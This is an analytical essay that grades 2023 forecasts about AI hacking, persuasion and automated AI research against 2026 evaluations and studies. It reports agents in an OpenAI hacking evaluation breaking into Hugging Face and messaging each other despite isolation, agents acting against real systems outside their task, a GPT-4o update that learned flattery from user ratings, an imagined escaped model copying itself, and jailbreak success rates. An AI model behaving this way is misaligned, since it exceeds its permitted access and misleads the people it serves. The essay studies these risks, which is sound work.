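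Other features made the test easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems from the start. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation. It had disabled the models' safeguards too, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public versions.

But the simulation also lacked some weaknesses of real networks. It was small, with no real users to make mistakes and no buildup of old systems. The models had no internet access or human help, and AISI thinks that better supporting software or a larger budget could improve their results.

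Haigh said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK companies' networks unaided, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

### Hundreds of agents and one target

The best evidence about scale comes from an accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI said that Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved.

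In *GPT-2030 and catastrophic drives*, published in November 2023, Steinhardt imagined an escaped model running thousands of copies and doing 50 years' worth of thinking in a week to find previously unknown flaws. The breach involved nearly as many agents, but they were running as part of OpenAI's own evaluation, whereas the model in his scenario had to take over other people's computers to run its copies.

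Steinhardt predicted that a model could attack many companies at once. The breach shows only that hundreds of copies can join an attack on one real company. A single incident also can't show how often such attacks would succeed, because failed attempts are less likely to become public.

In a small number of AISI's test runs, agents with internet access acted against real systems and people outside their task. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and had resumed most of its evaluations by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

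Cost is unlikely to prevent attacks on many targets. At the median price for GPT-6.2 Astra, a thousand runs like those on Zero Energy would cost $168,000. An attacker would still have to get around the model's safeguards and gain a first foothold in each network. Engadget mentions an AI-powered hack that took some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services offline for days, but doesn't say how much of it a model carried out.

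### Comparing models with human experts

Models are already much faster than people at some tasks. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve one of AISI's reverse-engineering tasks, which involve figuring out how a program works without its source code. AISI thought an expert could need about 12 hours, roughly 70 times as long.

Language models still can't solve the hardest hacking problems. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested models on 226 challenges involving real systems. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group, which Irregular calls Elite.

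OpenAI classifies its models' hacking ability by level, under a policy it calls the Preparedness Framework. It rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High. A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems and without human intervention.
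- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a high-level goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. In September Astra became the first model OpenAI designated Critical, OODA Loop reports. The second condition is close to the attacker Steinhardt described, and the Zero Energy results give it some outside support.

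The designation is still a company's judgement of its own product. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do, and OpenAI could also have a motive to exaggerate. But the label also has a downside for OpenAI, because its policy requires stronger safeguards for a model at this level.

Neither condition requires a model to outperform people. A direct test of that would give a team of experts the same network, starting position and time limit as the model. The NCSC's review of Zero Energy isn't a substitute, because the reviewers checked a design and didn't try to break in.

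### Whether defenders gain more

Several readers of the 2023 post objected that defenders would also have the model and could search their software for flaws before anyone attacked it. One reader imagined a defender who spends 10 hours securing a system and an attacker who spends 100 hours looking for a way in. If AI raised those figures to 1,000 and 100,000 hours, the reader expected the attacker to do much worse, despite a larger advantage in effort, because the system would have fewer flaws left to find.

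A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a program has *N* exploitable flaws. The defender finds and fixes a share *d* of them, and the attacker's search has a chance *a* of finding each flaw that remains. If the two searches are independent, the attacker's chance of finding at least one unfixed flaw is:

1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^N

If a program has 20 flaws, and the defender has a 90% chance of fixing each one and the attacker a 90% chance of finding each one that remains, the attacker has an 85% chance of finding at least one. Raising the defender's chance to 99% lowers the attacker's to 17%. These figures assume that the two find flaws independently, which is probably too pessimistic, since two people using the same model will tend to find the same flaws. Mythos Preview found little in curl after other AI tools had checked the code, which fits this pattern.

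Some readers thought defenders could eventually prove that their code has no exploitable flaws. An attacker has no equivalent way to win permanently. Another reader replied that attackers would then target the people who control the software.

The more immediate reply was that many owners never install fixes. Some routers and other devices run old software that their manufacturers have no process for updating. In the model above, *d* is zero for these owners, so an attacker with the same skill is almost certain to succeed, however many flaws defenders fix in other systems.

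The evidence on repair is encouraging where someone is responsible for the software. In a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, teams' AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. The average fix cost $152. These results date from August 2025, before the release of any model that has solved AISI's ranges.

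One of the 2023 readers also proposed giving defenders access to new models first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, but such a head start may be short. In July 2026 AISI found that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading models at hacking by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

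Safeguards can delay misuse only of models that developers control, because someone with an open-weight model can remove its safeguards altogether. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in twelve attempts on Astra still worked.

The NCSC's advice reflects how little time this leaves. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh addresses all organisations, not only those with valuable secrets. Help Net Security reports that he told them to install fixes within hours instead of days, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems they can't fix or monitor.

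The gap in Zero Energy's router came from a mistake in its settings, so even fast patching would not have closed it. AISI's own review missed the mistake. Proving a program's code correct offers no protection if someone connects the program to the wrong part of a network.

So far, the objection is strongest for software like curl, whose maintainers look for flaws and can fix them. It is much weaker for organisations with old equipment or slow updates, and the NCSC evidently expects there to be many of these.

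### How early the forecast has come true

Steinhardt gave no path for hacking between 2023 and 2030, so there are no intermediate values to compare results with, but the dates are still informative. According to Mozilla, a model matched elite researchers at finding flaws in spring 2026, about four years before the middle of 2030. By December 2026, about three and a half years early, models could complete an attack on a hardened simulated network.

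Both are well ahead of a forecast for 2030, but they don't establish that models are superhuman at hacking overall. Irregular's hardest challenges are still unsolved, and the public tests haven't included defenders who fight back. Attacks on many well-defended targets at once also remain a prediction.

AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. It also said in April that it would build ranges with real-time incident response. If a model repeatedly beats an alert security team on such a range, and does so more often than skilled human attackers, Steinhardt's claim will have come true. If defenders usually stop it, the 2026 results will look more like a measure of how quickly a model can break into an unmonitored network.

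## Grading the persuasion forecast

Steinhardt feared hacking, and he also feared that a model could pool what it learned from millions of conversations and become far better than any human at manipulating people, in chats and through news articles.

The forecast needs two grades, one for whether models become more persuasive than people and one for whether practising on users is the cause, because models could become more persuasive for other reasons.

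### Models against debaters and canvassers

The best test of persuasive ability comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or a model, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the models moved it.

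| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

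The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, received pay for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Before their second attempt, they spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the model would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. In the first two experiments, the models moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points, while the highest estimate for any of the 275 human persuaders was 9.9.

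The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the model raised it by 21 pence.

All these conversations took place in text between strangers. A canvasser might do better face to face, and a friend or doctor might have more influence still.

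### What makes a model persuasive

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The models also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

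*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments that show more fully what makes models more persuasive. They involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Most of the starting levels below first appeared in the journal version.

| Change to the model | Starting effect | Gain | Share of claims rated accurate |
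|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training computation (projected) | 10.6 points | 1.6 points | Rose with size when later training was the same |
| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 8.6 points | 3.5 points | Fell by 12.5 percentage points |
| Picking replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 7.3 points | 2.3 points | Fell by 2.2 percentage points |
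| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 points | 2.3 points | Fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |
| Personal information about the user | 8.5 points | 0.4 points | No figure |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the difference between them most likely came from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That difference is larger than the 3.2-point gain projected for a model trained with a hundred times as much computation.

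The more persuasive models made more false claims, but the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. Telling one model to make up information increased its share of inaccurate claims but not its persuasiveness. A model that tries to make many claims probably runs out of good ones. Listeners don't hold the errors against the model. In the 2026 experiments, whether people felt their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of claims that were false.

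The small gain from personal information is surprising, because many people expected AI to persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. A well-known experiment seemed to support that expectation. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and politics, the odds that the opponent would agree more with it after the debate were 81% higher than in debates between people. Without that information, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

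The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it, but that result came from a calculation error. The *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected p-value of 0.07, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The experiment is still a useful baseline for the forecast because it tested the model Steinhardt started from. Without personal information, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than an ordinary person, although its instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage would have limited how many claims it could make.

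Steinhardt's prediction about news articles has less support. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. For single messages, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found sharply diminishing returns to model size. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one, so the benefit of conversation may depend on how it is set up.

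### Whether models learned it from their users

None of these experiments tested a model that had learned to persuade from its conversations with the public. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from their own experiments to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, a chat model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the trained copy picked the one it rated most persuasive.

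At an average of nine minutes each, those conversations add up to about a year of non-stop talking. The canvassers in the later study had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, less than a fifth as many. A model talking with a million people at once would accumulate a year of conversation in about 30 seconds.

The method made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It improved commercial models by only about 0.6 points, from a baseline of 9.8. Training open models only to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect on how persuasive they were. Models can therefore learn persuasion from pooled experience, but a year's worth produced a modest gain, and nobody has tested the effect of thousands of years' worth.

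The experiments also recorded participants' stated opinions before and after each conversation. A chatbot company usually lacks this information, because ordinary users rarely reveal whether a chat changed their minds. The company would have to learn from something it can observe, such as purchases, donations or approval.

The nearest real case is training a model on user approval. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of replies that agree with them and 50% of replies that correct them. If a developer rewards the model for approval, it will learn to agree more often, even when the user is wrong. This can happen without anyone asking for flattery.

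Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

The episode supports part of Steinhardt's argument, since feedback from many users helped a model learn to exploit a common human weakness. But flattery mostly reinforces what people already believe, while he feared manipulation that would lead them to beliefs or actions they didn't intend. OpenAI also incorporated the feedback in a single update rather than continuously. User ratings may have helped make other commercial models more persuasive too, but outsiders can't check because the companies don't publish the details of their post-training.

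### From a paid conversation to lasting change

Most of the effect fades within months. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again four to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants received a new £1 bonus, those who had talked with the model or a canvasser no longer donated detectably more than the control group.

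A change of opinion also doesn't predict a change of behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Arguing with facts about the issue changed opinions most but increased signatures least. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

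Outside an experiment, a campaign first has to get people's attention, and few will spend 14 minutes debating policy with a chatbot unless someone pays them. A rough estimate of the effect on public opinion is:

average shift in the population = share of people who have the conversation × shift per conversation

If 2% of voters had such a conversation, the immediate shift of 12.9 points would move average opinion by about 0.26 points. Months later, only about 0.04 points would remain. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but nobody has measured that.

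Opponents can also weaken a model's influence by warning people that it is biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by only 28%, so such warnings are a partial defence. In a real campaign, opponents could also use a persuasive model of their own, which these experiments did not test.

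### Influence operations against the fears of 2023

Hackenburg and colleagues cite two forecasts from 2023. Sam Altman expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and researchers warned that propaganda and scams would need fewer human workers.

Propagandists have adopted language models. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including influence operations, scams and hacking, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Much of the work is routine. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media posts, automate logins, format data for spreadsheets and polish reports on their own work.

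There is much less evidence that these operations changed many minds. OpenAI found no sign that one China-linked operation had spread beyond a single platform. In August 2026 OpenAI described a campaign from Russia that promoted a supposed expert institute. Of 36 articles sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that when posts did attract attention, the popularity of the accounts behind them mattered more than the use of AI. In a dating scam it describes, targeted advertising seems to have drawn people in.

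AI hasn't removed the need for staff and money either. According to Bloomberg Government, OpenAI in February 2026 described a Chinese law-enforcement effort to suppress dissent as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". ChatGPT had refused when one person involved in the effort asked for help planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister.

This record has serious gaps. It includes only operations that companies caught and reported, and attention on social media is a poor measure of whether anyone changed their mind. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), some operators switch to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards get in their way, and Anthropic can no longer see what they do. Most of the recorded operations also posted content instead of holding the long conversations that worked best in experiments. That may be changing,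 since Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports of political campaigns and covert operations using AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public.

### Better than experts, but not through practice

Steinhardt's forecast about persuasive ability came true about four years early for text conversations between strangers. His claim that this ability would be "far greater" than human skill is harder to defend. The models moved opinion about 40% further than the coached debaters, a clear lead but much smaller than the gap he expected from a model with several orders of magnitude more practice than a con artist. The experiments tested open argument and appeals for charity, so they provide little evidence about fraud or about manipulating someone over months.

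The forecast's mechanism remains unproven, because no leading model is publicly known to have learned manipulation by pooling its conversations. Training on tens of thousands of scored conversations did make some models more persuasive, and user ratings helped make one model flatter its users. The models that beat the debaters apparently didn't need to learn from pooled conversations. They had broad knowledge and could fit 37 claims into a short chat, so their advantage came mainly from writing speed, which Steinhardt had forecast separately.

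## Judging scenarios of a datacenter full of AI researchers

Steinhardt separately estimated the models' speed, the number of copies and their pooled learning, and he expected people to direct the resulting workforce. Later writers combined the three and imagined millions of fast models doing AI research largely by themselves.

### Three scenarios built on speed and copies

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that models could plausibly automate AI research by 2027. Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The AI 2027 figures below describe that scenario's fictional leading company in September 2027.

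| | Steinhardt, 2023 | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Amodei, 2024 | AI 2027, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 1.8 million copies at 5× human speed | About 100 million human-equivalents, or 1 million copies at 100× | Millions of copies at 10× to 100× | 300,000 copies at 50× |
| Skill | Uneven | Equal to human AI researchers | Above a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Above any human AI researcher |
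| Shared learning | Copies average their weight changes | Copies learn from one another | Copies collaborate as people do | Daily updates to the weights |
| Direction | People | Models | Models, which ask for clarification when needed | Mostly models |
| Gain in research | No figure | A decade of progress in algorithms within a year | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 years | Algorithms improve 50 times faster |

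Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives the size of the workforce. Steinhardt's copies would match 9 million people thinking without a break, and those in AI 2027 would match 15 million.

Aschenbrenner used Steinhardt's rule for trading copies against speed, which exchanges 125 copies at 5× for one copy at 125×. The rule turns 100 million copies into 800,000, roughly his 1 million, but only if all 100 million already run at 5×. If 100 million is instead the number of people whose work the copies could match, there are only 20 million copies at 5×, and the exchange leaves 160,000. His million copies at 100× would do as much work as 100 million people, but under the rule the exchange should reduce total output.

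Amodei's numbers are also high compared with Steinhardt's. Amodei expected the hardware used for training to run millions of copies of a model at 10× human speed or more, whereas Steinhardt's figures allow about 300,000 copies at 5×. Reaching Amodei's numbers would require models that take much less compute to run, relative to the compute used to train them.

None of the three expected research to speed up in proportion to the workforce. In the AI 2027 scenario, the company has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed in March 2027, yet its algorithms improve only about four times faster. Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers speed up progress about tenfold. The disagreement is over how far the speedup should fall short of the growth in the workforce.

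### The limit set by waiting

Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl proposed for computers with many processors, gives the simplest version of the discount. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a researcher spends 20% of a project waiting for experiments. Thinking and programming five times faster makes the project 2.8 times faster, and doing them 125 times faster makes it 4.8 times faster. The gain can't exceed fivefold at any speed, because the waiting still takes a fifth of the original time.

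A company can partly get around this limit by running several projects at once, so that a model works on one project while another waits for results. This requires enough chips for all the experiments.

### Experiments, duplicated ideas and judgement

The most serious of the usual objections is probably that computation for experiments is scarce. Testing a new training method can take thousands of chips, and adding researchers doesn't increase the number available. Aschenbrenner considered this the most important bottleneck, but argued that automated researchers would get more from each experiment by testing ideas on small models, making fewer coding mistakes and thinking for much longer before each run. However, tests on small models can mislead, because some improvements disappear in larger ones.

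According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR tried to compare models and people on research that costs money, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed-up and that most of their time went into ideas that failed.

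Six models then tried to improve an already highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved an improvement of about 1.5%, which people could have made for about $3,750. GPT-5.5 achieved 1%, and the apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which models and people achieve the same improvement. It was between $0 and $3,300, and above it human labour produced more improvement for the same money. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

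The same test gives some support to a second objection, that many copies of one model will have the same ideas. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could be used in principle, but many weren't very original. A simple way to allow for duplication is:

effective labour = speed × copies^λ

If λ is 1, no effort is wasted, but if λ is 0.5, a hundred copies achieve only as much as one copy working ten times faster. If a company can exchange 125 copies for one that is 25 times faster, doing so increases effective labour when λ is below two thirds. Running fewer, faster copies could therefore be a better use of its chips for research, even though it lowers the total number of tokens.

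Research judgement, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, is harder to put in a formula. In January 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, the company's model is nearly as good as the best people at research engineering but only as good as the company's 25th-percentile scientist at choosing what to study. AI 2027 estimates that such a model would still triple the pace of algorithmic progress, with each human researcher managing a team of AI systems, although its mediocre judgement would limit the gain.

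Steinhardt expected that people would still choose the experiments and judge the results in 2030. His version of the scenario is the easiest to compare with 2026 because companies already work this way.

### What Anthropic reports about its own research

Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The title of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* refers to merged code. The article also reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. On a recurring test of making training code run faster, the best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

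The last result is impressive but comes from a task with a clear numerical goal. All these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and Anthropic released them days after filing to go public.

Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code as in earlier years. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity. Assuming that each line is as useful and concise as before, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) concludes from this figure that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output under several standard economic models. Others at METR disagree, and only Claude had checked his calculations. His assumption about code quality is also doubtful, because little of the extra code in the GitHub study turned into releases.

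In August, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. It held the same view in September, when it found no sustained doubling caused by AI. Two months later, an outside group gave a higher estimate.

### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. As Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes, METR saw scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and staffing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

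The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes to data from newer, unreleased models. Someone who looked only at public releases could reasonably have missed part of the acceleration.

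The estimate depends even more on the choice of data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore be catching up with competitors, or the companies may have sped up at different times. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

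METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress rose to 1.9 times the earlier rate, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate by itself. With the estimate of 1.4, the same share gives about 1.3.

Outsiders can't check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the information is commercially sensitive and that publishing the causes could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions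 but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

METR's judgement is more credible than a company's claim about itself because METR is independent. It doesn't accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also contradicted Anthropic, taking the view that the company's public risk report for August had understated the acceleration.

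Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. An estimate of 1.9 that could be as low as 1.5 doesn't establish this, especially since it uses a slow comparison period and the policy refers to the fastest earlier rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold in July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

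### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra argues that doubling progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. A model's capability depends on both training computation and better algorithms, and their growth rates add up. Suppose each originally contributes half of progress. If computation keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

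0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

If algorithms originally contributed two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Better algorithms also require experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter equally, in a standard economic formula called a Cobb–Douglas function:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment computation)

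If computation for experiments grows only at its usual rate, a twofold to threefold gain needs four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner, so she raises the current figure to about ten times. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

The result is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to a company-wide acceleration. An earlier survey had put the gain from Mythos Preview at fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic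 employees 4x more productive* questioned even that number and asked Anthropic to disclose the survey question and how long people had spent on it.

Cotra's figure is also sensitive to METR's estimate. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast and algorithms originally contributed half of it, algorithms have to improve 1.8 times as fast, which requires about 3.2 times as much labour rather than nine times as much.

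Amdahl's law can fit the higher numbers just as well. If AI made researchers 12 times faster at 73% of their work and no faster at the rest, algorithms would improve three times as fast, as Cotra's calculation requires. But Amdahl's law limits the pace to 3.7 times the original even if AI made that 73% instantaneous, while Cotra's formula has no limit because enough labour can make up for scarce experiments. Which formula is more accurate probably depends on whether AI keeps taking over the work that people still do themselves.

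### From 30,000 agents to researchers

These formulas help explain why Anthropic's 30,000 agents don't produce the output of 30,000 researchers. A hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers that added 30,000 agents, each as good as a person and never idle, would have 31 times the headcount. If duplicated work halved the gain on a logarithmic scale (a λ of 0.5), effective labour would rise 5.6-fold. If compute for experiments didn't increase, algorithms would improve about 2.4 times as fast as before. If algorithms had contributed half of all progress, the company's models would improve only 1.7 times as fast.

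These inputs are invented, so the result is an illustration, not an estimate for Anthropic. The assumptions about the agents are also generous, because real agents spend time waiting for programs to run, fail on many long tasks and produce code that people have to review. Cotra makes the same point about human teams, where ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one.

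Extra agents waste less effort when the work divides easily, but another agent may add almost nothing when the hard part is finding one good idea.

### The sceptical reading

Naam finds that time horizons in real work are much shorter than benchmarks imply, and argues that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's agents could finish with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

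This is strong evidence against a self-directed workforce, which would have to complete long tasks reliably. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding at Anthropic, because a model that often fails alone can still save a researcher days if the researcher notices the failures. METR was told that this kind of help caused most of the speed-up. Naam also used little or no Anthropic data, because the company hasn't published results as detailed as OpenAI's.

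His objection is stronger when applied to which abilities account for Anthropic's faster progress. The index mostly reflects tasks with clear answers. If Claude is improving quickly on those but slowly at choosing experiments, the acceleration may speed up later research less than the index would lead us to expect. McCandlish summarised METR's view as that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

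### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

The three later scenarios matter mainly because better models could speed up work on still better ones. In July 2026, METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a paper that models whether this feedback could sustain itself.

A simplified example shows how limited computation for experiments can stop progress from accelerating. Suppose each doubling of capability also doubles the research a company does in a month, while the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research because the easy ideas are gone. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next would take 9, then just under 7, and progress would keep accelerating. Now suppose the computation available for experiments stays fixed and matters as much as labour. Doubling the labour then increases research by only 41%, so each doubling takes about 6% longer than the last and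 progress gradually slows.

A shortage of experiments could therefore determine whether the feedback continues or dies out. METR saw no significant limit on algorithms, computation or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

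Cotra says a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year, which is earlier than the AI 2027 team has projected. One year of faster progress on one company's index is weak evidence for this extrapolation, although forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. Zvi reports that before the assessment, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

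Kokotajlo and other readers told Steinhardt in 2023 that AI would speed up its own development early enough for GPT-2030's abilities to arrive before 2030. METR's estimate suggests that Kokotajlo was right about the early speedup, at least at one company.

Faster progress could change the forecast substantially. In October 2025, 57 months remained until the middle of 2030. If progress had been on schedule until then, the abilities Steinhardt predicted would arrive in early 2028 at twice the expected pace, or in early 2029 at 1.4 times the expected pace. Neither date requires a datacenter of self-directed AI researchers, because people were still choosing the work and checking the results when METR measured the speed-up.
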